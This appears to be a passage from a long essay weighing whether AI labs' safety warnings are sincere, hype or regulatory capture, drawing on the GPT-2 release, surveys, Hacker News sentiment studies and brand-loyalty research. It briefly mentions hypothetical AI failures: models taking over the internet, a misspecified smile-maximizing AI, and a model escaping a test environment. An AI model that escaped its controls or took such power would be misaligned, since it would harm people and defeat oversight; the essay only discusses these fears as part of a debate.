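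OpenAI then released the model in stages. In May it published a version with 345 million parameters and gave selected partners the larger ones. In August it published one with 774 million. By then, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions already available and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model.

Some organizations outside OpenAI also withheld models. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that Hugging Face decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, and that the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large versions of GROVER, a similar model. These organizations may have been following OpenAI's example, but they had no stake in making OpenAI's product look powerful.

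The full model came out in November. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while conceding that the company could not know of every threat. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. When OpenAI's partners at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million-parameter version scored 6.72. OpenAI treated the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

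Developers still have reason to cite GPT-2. OpenAI withheld the model as potentially harmful, released it nine months later and reported no strong evidence of harm. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who both signed the announcement, later helped found Anthropic, which restricted Claude Mythos in 2026. But the episode is weak evidence about OpenAI's honesty. Spam and fake articles written by language models are now common, so OpenAI was roughly right about the technology, though probably too worried about this particular model.

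A cautious lab should also expect most of its alarms to be false. Suppose a lab withholds a model whenever it sees a 10 percent chance of serious misuse, and its estimates are perfectly accurate. Nine out of ten of its alarms will still come to nothing. If the cases are independent, the chance of five false alarms in a row is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

so five harmless releases should barely lower anyone's trust in it. If the lab had put the risk at 50 percent each time, the chance would be only about 3 percent, and readers would be right to stop believing its estimates. People who say that labs cry wolf therefore need to check how confident the earlier warnings were. The boy in the fable said he had seen a wolf, whereas OpenAI in 2019 said it was unsure whether it needed to keep the gate shut.

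Labs can still do damage with warnings they don't quantify. Jones describes hearing of each new "catastrophe" and not knowing whether it is catastrophic or a company is about to sell shares. If a lab stated its probabilities and published its tests, readers could hold it accountable later, which is roughly what EFF wanted in 2019.

### Distant risks and present harms

People who call these warnings a distraction assume that attention is limited. Journalists and legislators who spend a month on human extinction have less time for biased software, privacy violations and misinformation, which people can already document. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, has called the extinction narrative a diversion used by the same people who invest in AI companies.

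Legum (2026) makes the related accusation in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* that talk of safety covers for a lack of restraint. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and warned that models might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Legum found the proposed remedies relatively toothless and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own work. But a company that wants every lab to slow down together may sincerely see little point in slowing down alone.

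The most careful test of the distraction charge is by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They reconstruct it as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk, which they define as the risk of human extinction, has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation;
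- it lets companies frame public discussion around the future;
- it leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that warnings caused the increase. They thought it simpler to assume that ChatGPT attracted the money and that the rapid development that followed raised fears. Tobacco and energy executives were also prominent in policy debates about their industries, as AI executives are now, but they usually played down the risks. AI companies also don't consistently steer discussion toward the future. Google's chief executive, for example,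 publicly called the biased output of its image generator unacceptable, and the company took the feature offline.

Legislators do not seem very distracted. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise as a general rule, because attention to one kind of risk can increase attention to another. They cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread, and that AI ethics organizations kept their funding. But they accept that some trade-offs exist, since cleaning biased training data, for example, might do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

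The analysis makes a persuasive case that the charge lacks evidence, but a weaker case that the charge is false. Interest in present harms might have grown much faster if nobody had been talking about extinction. AI was spreading quickly, so steady interest could even mean that attention to these harms wasn't keeping up. The evidence also dates from 2024 or earlier, long before Coxon's resignation was in the news. Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Readers who discount lab employees' claims because of their interests have reason to discount this analysis somewhat too.

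### Rules that shut out competitors

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain an advantage by shaping the rules meant to restrain them. In AI, the advantage would come from compliance costs, since tests, audits and lawyers can cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. If compliance cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, a lab with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 percent of that revenue on it, while a startup with $20 million in revenue would spend everything it took in. A rule that required developers to monitor every user or recall a model would also amount to a ban on open-weight models, because developers can't do either once they have published a model's parameters.

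Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, makes the open-model case against Anthropic. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models, and Nvidia organized a letter opposing them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not sign at first. OpenAI and Google joined a few days later, after news coverage had focused on their absence. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign but said it opposed a ban. Masnick argues that Anthropic nonetheless wanted to ban everything that makes the models good.

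If the capture charge were true, Anthropic would be expected to take this position, but a company that sincerely feared models it could not recall would probably take it too. Nvidia isn't neutral either, since it sells chips to people who run open models.

The best version of the charge holds even if the warnings are sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine. But Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the proposal comes from the company that is winning the race, is preparing to sell shares and boasts of a $30 trillion market. On this argument, Amodei's warning is a reason to give him less power. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, similarly wants regulation but doesn't want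 Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

An expensive license protects established companies from new ones. A limit on how fast the most advanced models improve hurts the leader most, because companies that are behind can use the time to catch up. Amodei's proposals look more like this kind of limit. As Legum describes them, outside evaluators would get "ongoing, employee-like access" to the top companies' models and training, and the companies would agree on common standards and limits on unchecked progress. That would be an odd request from a leading company that wanted only to protect its lead. But an agreement among the leaders could still protect them from new competitors if they also decided who was allowed to compete, so Karpf's question about who sets the pace is important.

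### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, called all three charges clearly false in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 15, 2026). He gave three reasons: experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

On expert opinion, Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72 percent wanted more research on AI safety. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey is the fourth in a series that began in 2016. For the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*,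 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers and checked whether some groups had been more willing to respond than others.

The survey is strong evidence that companies did not invent the fear. It does not show that unaffiliated researchers are "just as concerned" as lab employees, because the figures Alexander gives do not compare the two groups. The question as he quotes it also has no deadline. A professor who sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe at some point is not endorsing Coxon's claim that it could come by the end of the decade. If the labs are exaggerating, it may be about how soon the danger will arrive.

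Alexander also mentions the three researchers known as the godfathers of AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger, and Yoshua Bengio turned to activism the same year. Yann LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried. If warnings of extinction were an obviously good way to sell AI, LeCun would have a commercial reason to give them too.

The evidence about Amodei is more complicated than Alexander suggests. Alexander dates Amodei's concern to October 2013, when Amodei, then a biophysics researcher at Stanford, spent an afternoon or so arguing with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the strategy of MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute.

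In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Amodei took the problem seriously but doubted Yudkowsky's version of it. He suggested, for instance, that many potentially world-ending AIs might misunderstand the world so badly that they would fail before they became a threat. Yudkowsky gave an example of an AI that pursues smiles instead of happiness and fills the universe with smiling faces. Amodei found this class of failure implausible, according to the summary published by MIRI (2014).

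An even earlier document, the record of a phone call (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), shows more doubt. Jaan Tallinn compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that "there may or may not be a bomb", and that trying to defuse it might set it off.

These records show that Amodei was thinking about the danger years before he could profit from it, but they don't support Alexander's claim that he was giving "the exact same warnings". He became more alarmed later, and we can't tell from the dates alone whether evidence or incentives changed his mind.

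Alexander's evidence from 2017 is a closer match. Amodei, who by then worked at OpenAI, said on a podcast that he hoped to get AI organizations to cooperate on safety. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. If that recollection is accurate, an executive focused on money did not see a commercial opportunity in the proposal. This supports Alexander's view that the plot would be a poor one. Swoboda and colleagues add support by pointing out that frightening the public is likely to bring a company more regulation.

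Even so, a person who was sincere in 2017 could exaggerate in 2026, when far more money is at stake. Alexander's reply works well against people who think the labs made the danger up. It is much weaker against Serazio, who allows that the warnings may be honest, and it barely answers Karpf, whose objection would stand even if Amodei had never exaggerated.

### What would tell the charges apart?

If warnings are advertising, lab leaders should sound more frightened in public than in private, and should stop giving warnings when they start to drive customers away. The little evidence about their private views suggests the opposite. Coxon said that executives toned down their fears for the press, and Alexander describes Amodei constantly insisting inside OpenAI that its work was too dangerous to release. Internal messages from the weeks before a major warning would be much better evidence. Researchers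 could also test whether warnings help sell a product by showing investors or business customers the same product with and without a warning and asking what they would pay.

If labs warn of extinction to distract from present harms, as critics charge, we would expect them to do it more when they face lawsuits or bad publicity over those harms, and coverage of the harms to fall afterward. We would also expect labs to resist rules about present harms while welcoming rules about future ones. A company that supported both kinds of rules would be hard to accuse of distraction.

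Regulatory capture should show up in the details of legislation. A lab seeking protection from competitors would favor expensive licenses and restrictions on open models, and would oppose exemptions for small developers. It would have little interest in rules that applied only to the largest companies.

Another explanation is that lab staff are true believers. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport acknowledges that OpenAI may have wanted a good hacking score before selling shares, but thinks ideology drives more of the labs' irresponsible behavior. If he is right, we should expect the labs to keep taking risks to reach superintelligence even when a safer, duller product would earn them more money.

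## Why do cynical comments do well?

The evidence that Hacker News users reward sneering is patchier than the usual complaints about the site suggest. If they do reward it, a dismissive comment will appear near the top of a thread about a safety claim whether or not the claim deserves one.

### What the vote counts show

Dubach (2026), in *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*, used software to classify the tone of about 32,000 posts and 340,000 comments. The software rated nearly 65 percent as negative. Negative posts averaged 35.6 points, compared with 28 for all posts.

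This comparison understates the gap, because the average for all posts includes the negative ones. If 65 percent of the posts average 35.6 points and the whole set averages 28, the remaining posts average

$$\frac{28 - 0.65 \times 35.6}{0.35} \approx 13.9$$

so negative posts scored about two and a half times as much as the others. But Dubach also found that a small fraction of posts take most of the points, and a few huge stories can raise an average by themselves. The typical negative post may have done no better than the typical positive one.

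The main results come from DistilBERT, a language model small enough to run on all the data. Developers commonly train classifiers like this on film reviews, with no neutral category, so a dry bug report can easily count as negative. Dubach acknowledges that the classifier may be biased toward negative labels, but tried five other models and found a negative skew in all of them.

*350M Tokens Don't Lie*, by the software company Outerbounds, found the opposite. It used a larger model, Llama 3 70B, to rate the comment threads under about 100,000 fairly popular posts from January 2020 to June 2023. Most ratings were positive, though they declined modestly over time. But the model never gave a thread the middle score of 5, and it gave a very low score to one discussion that looked mostly supportive. The two measurements disagree about whether the site is mainly positive or negative, which is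 a good reason not to rely on the 65 percent figure. The gap in points is a little more reliable, because a classifier that leans negative can still separate harsher posts from milder ones.

Even a perfect classifier could not show that negativity causes votes. Dubach thinks controversial subjects probably attract both criticism and attention. A report that a company sold its users' data will sound negative however calmly someone writes it, and people will upvote it because it matters. To isolate the effect of tone, a researcher would have to post the same news with randomly chosen wording.

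The scores are also for stories, since comment scores on Hacker News aren't public. The best available source on comments is dang, the site's moderator. Around 2020, dang wrote that people rush in to say what they dislike about something and that "critical/indignant comments get upvoted", which dang called a weakness of the voting system. Moderators therefore push petty and indignant comments down when they find them at the top of a thread. About a year later, dang added that upvotes alone would leave the site dominated by indignation and sensationalism. No published numbers back these claims, but dang can see the votes and has no reason to make the site look bad.

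### Why readers overestimate hostility

The same moderator thinks readers exaggerate how hostile the site is. dang described a "notice-dislike bias" in reply to a user who felt Hacker News was always against Google. A large site contains comments of every kind, but people remember the ones that annoyed them and judge the whole site by those. People on the other side of the argument remember different comments and conclude that the site is biased against them.

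In a longer version from about June 2026, dang distinguished how often readers notice a hostile comment from how strongly it affects them, and argued that two or three can permanently set a reader's impression. The effect is stronger on Hacker News than on Reddit or X because everyone shares the same threads and keeps meeting people they disagree with. In one case, someone tried to prove how vile Hacker News was by linking to a reply that came from Twitter.

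A user called johnfn replied that hostility about AI was of a different kind. Nobody had attacked johnfn's engineering ability in years of arguments about the programming language TypeScript, but critics of AI did so when they ran out of other arguments. dang attributed the difference to stronger feelings about AI, and added that negativity makes comments worse, partly because angry or frightened people repeat themselves.

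Because of this bias, readers' impression that the site is hostile is poor evidence that it is. The site may still be hostile, and voters may still favor indignant comments. If dang is right on both points, voters promote harsh comments, moderators remove some of that harshness, and readers remember more of it than they saw.

### Negative comments and cynical ones

Dubach's negative category includes criticism of technology, skepticism toward announcements, complaints about the industry and frustration with programming tools. Most of it is substantive, and very little of it has to be cynical. For example, a comment pointing out that OpenAI's test environment had a path to the internet criticizes the environment without assuming anything about anyone's motives. A classifier might well score a cynical comment as cheerful, such as a joke that the danger will pass once the shares are sold.

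Sentiment scores can also mislead because they don't show what a commenter feels negative about. Posts about international students were among the most negative in Outerbounds' data because commenters sympathized with the students' difficulties. *Sixteen year trends in AI doom on HN* (easygenes, 2026) has a similar problem. It used an AI judge to score top posts and comments for disgruntled pessimism about AI, and found a record high last spring. A commenter terrified by Coxon's warning and one who thought it was a stunt could both raise that score. It was also an April Fools' project, so the trend deserves only modest weight.

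Hacker News has had a rule about negative comments since 2015. In *New Hacker News Guideline*, Altman (2015), who then ran Y Combinator, asked users to "avoid gratuitous negativity" and contrasted critical thinking with "shallow cynicism". He worried mainly that meanness would discourage people from building new things. The rule is mostly about substance and manners, so a polite, detailed accusation of bad faith easily complies with it, even if the commenter would make the same accusation whatever the company did.

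### Harsh critics look clever

Nobody seems to have measured how cynicism itself affects votes, but psychologists have studied how it affects a speaker's reputation. In the early 1980s, Teresa Amabile showed 55 students excerpts from two *New York Times* book reviews by the same reviewer. She removed the reviewer's name and edited the wording to make a positive and a negative version of each. As she recalled in an account quoted by The Dish (2014), the students thought the negative author was smarter "by a lot", but also crueler and less warm.

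Amabile published two such experiments in 1983 as *Brilliant but Cruel*. According to its abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, negative reviewers seemed more intelligent and expert even when independent judges had rated the content of the positive review as better and more forceful. Voters who behave like these students could push a weak dismissal above a good defense even if they don't dislike the company involved.

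Critics may also respond to this incentive. Amabile and a colleague had reported a year earlier that people judged others' work more harshly when they felt insecure about their intellectual standing or expected a higher-status audience, according to *The cruelty incentive* (2023). A thread full of strangers who might know more than you seems like a similar setting, although neither experiment involved a forum.

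One explanation is that people associate criticism with expertise, so finding a flaw can make someone look like an expert. *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, a field experiment on how scientists evaluate research proposals, connects this association with the sociologist Robert Merton's idea that science depends on "organized skepticism".

The effect of cynicism probably depends on the audience's habits. Kim and Goodman's (2023) working paper on consumer reviews, *Are Critics More Credible?*, reports that negative reviewers seem less credible where positive reviews are the norm. This suggests people partly reward whoever sounds like the rest of the group. If so, a dismissive comment would help its author on a site where dismissal is common and could hurt them in a forum of enthusiasts.

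### The cynical genius

Amabile's reviewers criticized books, whereas *The cynical genius illusion* (Stavrova and Ehlebracht, 2019) covers cynicism about people's motives. It examines whether people think cynics are clever and whether cynics actually are.

In the first experiment, 195 Americans read about a cynical person and an idealistic one and chose which should do various tasks. They chose the cynic 70 percent of the time for tasks that required thinking, such as solving a math problem or proofreading an essay, and 6 percent of the time for social tasks, such as cheering up a lovesick teenager. Participants who were not cynical themselves had the same preferences.

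The researchers then repeated the experiment with 190 new participants, leaving out the social tasks and describing the second person's views as "positive" instead of "idealistic", which might suggest naivety. The preference for the cynic fell to 56 percent. It was 62 percent among 137 German students who saw the two people's answers to a questionnaire. When 152 British adults could choose any mixture of the two characters for the thinking tasks, they chose one that was 56 percent cynical on average. The belief appeared every time, but much of the large result in the first experiment was due to its wording.

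The belief that cynical people are smarter is mostly wrong. Among 9,197 German adults, people who did better on tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and similar skills were less cynical, with a correlation of −0.25. Among another 879 young Germans, higher cognitive ability at 16 to 18 predicted less cynicism up to seven years later. In surveys of about 192,000 people in 30 countries, the average correlation between cynicism and skill ranged from −0.14 to −0.19, depending on the skill.

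These relationships are weak. A correlation of −0.25 means test scores account for about 6 percent of the differences in cynicism, so we can't infer that a particular cynical commenter is unintelligent. The surveys asked whether most people can be trusted, but a person can trust their neighbors while suspecting everything OpenAI publishes. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since people who distrust what others know may learn less from them.

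The differences between countries are more useful for judging forums. The correlation between literacy and cynicism was −0.29 in Denmark, which had the strongest rule of law and least corruption of the 30 countries, and −0.07 in Russia, which scored worst. Highly skilled people were much more cynical where institutions were corrupt, while people with the least education and skill were about equally cynical everywhere. Stavrova and Ehlebracht suggest that cynicism is a reasonable default for people who can't tell who is trustworthy.

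Later work helps explain why a forum might value cynics whom people would avoid elsewhere. In *Cynical, But Useful?* (Spiridonova, Stavrova and colleagues, 2023), 244 British employees rated a manager described as either cynical or trusting. They rated the cynical manager better at preventing misconduct (4.67 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale), much better at detecting it, and far worse at encouraging people to do good work. In a second experiment, participants were less likely to hire the cynic and offered a lower salary. In a third, this reluctance shrank when the job was largely about preventing misconduct. Commenters on a lab's announcement are doing something close to that job, and the people who upvote them don't have to work with them.

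### The case for distrust

Competent people may become cynical when their surroundings justify it, and AI labs have given people some cause for cynicism. In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI, but it dissolved the team the following May.

The lab also knows far more than its readers, because it has run the tests, seen the failures and chosen which results to publish. If it would call its safeguards strong whether or not they were, the claim is almost no evidence that they are, and a reader can ignore it without assuming that anyone lied.

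Doubt also carries little risk for most readers. A hobbyist who wrongly dismisses a press release loses almost nothing, while one who repeats a false claim may look gullible. Cynics also seldom find out when they are wrong. Stavrova and Ehlebracht note that someone who refuses to trust a stranger usually never learns whether the stranger was honest, so people remember betrayals but don't see what they lost through distrust. Hacker News threads have often closed before the evidence that could prove a cynical comment wrong comes out.

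### The costs of the two errors

Whether distrust is wise depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is true, $B$ the cost of acting on it if it is false, and $D$ the cost of dismissing it if it is true. Acting on the claim is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{B}{B + D}$$

Suppose a lab warns that its model can break into a common type of server. For an administrator who runs such servers, acting on a false warning wastes a weekend, and ignoring a true one leads to a break-in that is 50 times as bad. The administrator should therefore patch the servers if the chance that the warning is true is above 1/51, or about 2 percent, even if the warning is probably hype.

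Now suppose the lab says that its model never leaks confidential records, and a hospital is deciding whether to use it. Believing a false assurance does 50 units of harm, and rejecting a true one does 1 unit, in lost convenience. The threshold for believing the lab becomes 50/51, or about 98 percent, whereas the administrator needs hardly any confidence with the same lab and the same amounts of harm.

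Stavrova and Ehlebracht trace the appeal of cynicism partly to the rule "better safe than sorry". That rule supports distrusting a lab's reassurances, but it usually supports taking the lab's warnings seriously. A commenter who dismisses both as marketing therefore can't defend both dismissals as caution.

The harm from a wrong judgment also varies between readers. Someone who builds products on open-weight models may expect people to use a warning to justify banning those models. If supporting restrictions over a false alarm would do this person 20 units of harm, the threshold rises from 2 percent to 20/70, or 29 percent. This person can reasonably want better evidence than the administrator does, but that doesn't affect whether the warning is true.

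Readers could also judge each claim separately, but they will make mistakes and it takes time. Suppose a reader who does this accepts a fraction $h$ of the true claims and a fraction $f$ of the false ones, and spends $k$ on checking each. Judging claims individually beats dismissing all of them only if

$$p\,h\,D > (1-p)\,f\,B + k$$

The left side is what the reader gains by accepting true claims, and the right side is what the reader loses by accepting false ones and by checking. Suppose 30 percent of a series of reassurances are true, with $B = 3$ and $D = 1$. A reader who accepts 60 percent of the true ones and 40 percent of the false ones gains 0.18 per claim and loses 0.84, even if checking takes no effort, so this reader is better off distrusting everything. A reader who accepts 90 percent of the true ones and only 5 percent of the false ones gains 0.27 and loses about 0.11, so this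 reader is better off judging each claim. If checking uses up 0.2 per claim, even the second reader is better off distrusting everything.

Blanket distrust is therefore a good policy for people who can't tell true reassurances from false ones, or who would rather spend their time on something else. The result is the opposite for warnings. If only 5 percent are true, with $B = 1$ and $D = 50$, the average loss per warning is 2.5 from dismissing them all, 1.38 from following the poor judge's individual verdicts, and 0.95 from acting on every one. Acting on every warning therefore gives that reader the lowest loss.

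These invented numbers leave out how labs would respond. Labs would have more reason to exaggerate if everyone acted on every warning. But if everyone dismissed every statement, a lab would gain no more public trust from careful evidence than from a slogan, so universal distrust can help produce the uninformative announcements that justify it.

The calculation also depends on whose losses are counted. A commenter who ridicules a true warning is rarely harmed by the break-in, but people who read the comment and leave their servers unpatched might be. So a policy can be sensible for one person to follow privately and still be a poor one to recommend to thousands of others.

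### Motive stories and demands for evidence

People who don't believe an announcement can respond with "show us the test results" or "they're only saying this to raise money." Asking for test results identifies something that would change the speaker's mind. The accusation about money often doesn't, because a cynic can find a bad motive in whatever a lab does. If the lab withholds a model, the cynic can say it wants the model to look powerful, and if it releases the model, that it never believed the danger. The cynic can also call a pause in training publicity and a decision to continue greed.

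A lab's decision doesn't support a cynical explanation if a sincere lab would have been just as likely to make it. Suppose a commenter thinks a lab interested only in money is as likely to withhold a dangerous model as a sincere lab is. Withholding the model then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it isn't evidence of either motive. Neither is releasing it, because the probabilities of the two outcomes must add up to 1 for each kind of lab. The commenter may be right about the money, but can't cite the lab's latest decision as evidence.

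A claim about someone's motives can be tested when it includes a prediction, for example that executives will be calmer in private than in public. A skeptic who asks for evidence can also hold an unfalsifiable position. They might ask for an independent evaluation, then reject evaluators who got access from the lab because the lab gave it to them, and reject those without access as uninformed. Each objection may be reasonable, but together they rule out every possible evaluator.

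Telling people to be suspicious in general doesn't teach them which doubts evidence could settle. Emma Hoes and colleagues tested three common responses to misinformation (fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of the problem) on more than 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), they reported that all three lowered belief in false information but also made true information seem less credible.

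The harm depends on how much of what people read is true. Suppose a warning lowers belief in every statement by 10 percentage points. If 90 out of 100 statements are true, the average reader stops believing nine true statements and one false one. If only 10 are true, the reader stops believing one true statement and nine false ones. In both cases the reader is no better at telling true statements from false ones. A popular comment that everything labs publish is marketing could have a similar effect, although Hoes and colleagues did not test forum comments. A comment pointing out that a particular test lacked a control group gives readers a reason to doubt that test without changing their opinion of others.

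## Does liking a product make people trust its maker's safety claims?

Some commenters like a lab's product and may therefore believe the lab too easily. This attachment becomes fandom when the company, product or camp is part of a person's identity. AI labs have many fans, but no published study seems to have tested whether people who like a lab's chatbot are more likely to believe the lab's safety claims. The nearest evidence comes from opinion polls, research on Reddit posts, and studies of people who love their cars and phones.

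### What changes opinion on Reddit

In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 posts written between October 2022 and December 2025 in 20 subreddits about AI products. They used a language model to find posts that named an AI company or model and, when a post named only one, to classify the author's attitude toward it. The language model rated 38 percent of these posts as negative, 20 percent as positive and the rest as neutral.

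Opinions of OpenAI and Anthropic moved in opposite directions. The negative share of posts about OpenAI rose from 27 percent in late 2022 to 46 percent in late 2025, mostly as the neutral share shrank. For Anthropic, the positive share rose from about 20 percent in late 2023 to 35 percent in late 2025, while the negative share fell from 49 to 27 percent.

The researchers explain these changes mainly by what the products did for people. Claude 4 had the best reception of any release they studied, with the share of positive posts rising by 5.3 percentage points and the share of negative posts falling by 10.5. They credit Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic opened to everyone at the same time. It appeared in 13 of 100 posts they sampled from before the release and 64 of 100 from after it, although they drew the later sample from the topics that had grown most. OpenAI's worst reception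 came in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and gave most users no choice. The share of negative posts rose by 10.3 points as people complained about lost features and broken work routines.

Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, made both positive and negative posts more common. Musk had promised a "maximally truth-seeking" AI, and users judged the model partly by what they thought of him and his politics.

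The share of positive posts can rise without anyone changing their mind. If Claude Code attracted thousands of contented programmers, posts about Anthropic would become more positive even if earlier users felt the same as before. The classifier also made mistakes. In a test, human annotators agreed with 22 of its 34 positive labels, so the trends are more reliable than the exact percentages.

The study also provides little evidence about whether people believe safety claims. Its category "Trust & Reliability", for example, covers posts about errors, inconsistent answers and downtime. A programmer could praise Claude Code while thinking Anthropic's warnings are nonsense, and the classifier would still count the praise as positive.

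### What Reddit users mean by trust

Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, studied trust more directly. They collected 230,576 posts from 39 subreddits, had people label a sample of about 2,200, and used GPT-5.1 to label the rest. They found trust in generative AI in 31 percent of posts, distrust in 26 percent, both in 1 percent and neither in 41 percent. Personal experience was the main reason for both trust and distrust. People cited their opinion of the companies more often when explaining distrust, which suggests that a lab's reputation hurts trust in its products on Reddit more often than it helps.

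About 74,400 posts expressed at least some trust. Of these, 70,851 (95 percent) expressed trust in the AI's competence, 21,887 (29 percent) in its benevolence, meaning good intentions, and 8,480 (11 percent) in its integrity, meaning adherence to ethical principles that users accept. Benevolence and integrity are defined here as qualities of the AI, not of the lab that made it, although they sound similar to sincerity.

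The integrity figure is also uncertain because annotators disagreed about what counted as integrity. At least one annotator saw it in 580 of the sample posts, but a majority saw it in only 58. No model in the main comparison scored above 0.3 out of 1 at detecting it.

### Polls about the companies

*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), published by the polling company Morning Consult, gives results from a May 2026 poll of 1,048 American adults. In it, 24 percent agreed that AI products help people work more effectively, 13 percent that AI companies are "sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products", and 12 percent that the companies' leaders are generally credible. The report does not compare people who like the products with people who don't. But even if everyone who called the companies sincere also said the products help, they would make up only 13 of the 24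 percentage points. So at least 11 in 24 of the people who said the products help, or nearly half, did not call the companies sincere.

Trust has not risen with use recently, either. The share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 31 percent in May 2024 to 49 percent in April 2026. Average net trust in ten AI brands (the share who trust a brand minus the share who don't) peaked at about 12 points in October 2025 and then fell to 8.5. These are national averages, so trust could still have risen among new users while falling faster among everyone else.

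Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 and found that the 6 percent who used AI every day, both at work and at home, trusted AI companies more than other people did. But they also trusted every other institution in the survey more, including government, so they may be early adopters who tend to trust institutions in general. Despite this trust, 74 percent of them supported government involvement in AI, compared with 71 percent of the public. Anthropic has an interest in how people read these results, but this finding gives little support to the idea that heavy users defer to AI companies.

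*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people whether they trusted the creators of language models to "put safety over profits", but averaged the answers with those from two other questions about trust. Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by showing people the same safety claim under the name of a lab they like or one they dislike, and asking how likely it is to be true.

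### How attachment could spread

In *Brand Community*, Muniz and O'Guinn (2001) studied admirers of Macintosh computers, Saab cars and the Ford Bronco. They found that these groups had the traditional marks of a community, including a sense of belonging, shared rituals and traditions, and a feeling of moral responsibility. Subreddits devoted to one lab's chatbot have some of the same features. Someone who attacks the company there can seem to be attacking its customers.

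Loyalty to one brand often brings hostility to its rivals, which marketing researchers call oppositional loyalty. *Brand attachment and oppositional loyalty* surveyed 453 members of online communities for Xiaomi phones. Members who were more attached to the brand were more likely to speak badly of rivals, enjoy their misfortunes and act against them. When being moral was more central to a member's identity, attachment was less strongly linked to enjoying rivals' misfortunes and more strongly linked to speaking badly of them. If AI users are similar, fans of one lab who care more about being moral may be especially ready to criticize another lab's safety record.

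Hostility toward a rival can also spread to those connected with it. *Intergroup Contact in the Wild* (2019), a study of basketball forums, cites research showing that racing fans thought less of companies that sponsored drivers they disliked. It also cites a study showing that baseball fans could enjoy a powerful rival's defeat more than their own team's success. A person who prefers Claude might therefore believe the worst of OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in without trusting Anthropic's claims any more readily. Researchers who looked only for excessive trust in the favorite lab would miss this hostility.

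People tend to hold unwelcome claims to a higher standard than welcome ones, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Someone who relies on Claude Code for their daily work would rather not learn that Anthropic is reckless. They might therefore accept Anthropic's safety assurance after finding one reason to believe it, but reject OpenAI's over a single doubt. Each decision can look careful on its own, so someone would have to compare them to notice the bias.

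Good experience with a product is still some evidence about its safety. It can rule out frequent failures, but is nearly useless for the rare ones that safety claims are often about. Suppose a lab says its safeguard fails in one conversation in a million, and the true rate might instead be one in 10,000. The chances that a user has 1,000 conversations without a failure are

$$0.999999^{1000} \approx 0.999 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.905$$

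A user who was initially 50 percent confident in the lab's figure should become only about 52 percent confident. Years of satisfactory coding would provide even less evidence about whether an unreleased model could escape from a test environment.

Trust in the maker can also come before use of the product. In February 2026, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to let its AI be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's US App Store within days. Some of the rise had other causes, since Claude had already climbed from 42nd place into the top ten after its Super Bowl advertisements, according to Fortune (2026). ChatGPT later regained first place, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store*. Anyone who installed Claude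 because they admired Anthropic's stand trusted the company first, so a survey showing that Claude users trust Anthropic would not prove that using Claude had created that trust.

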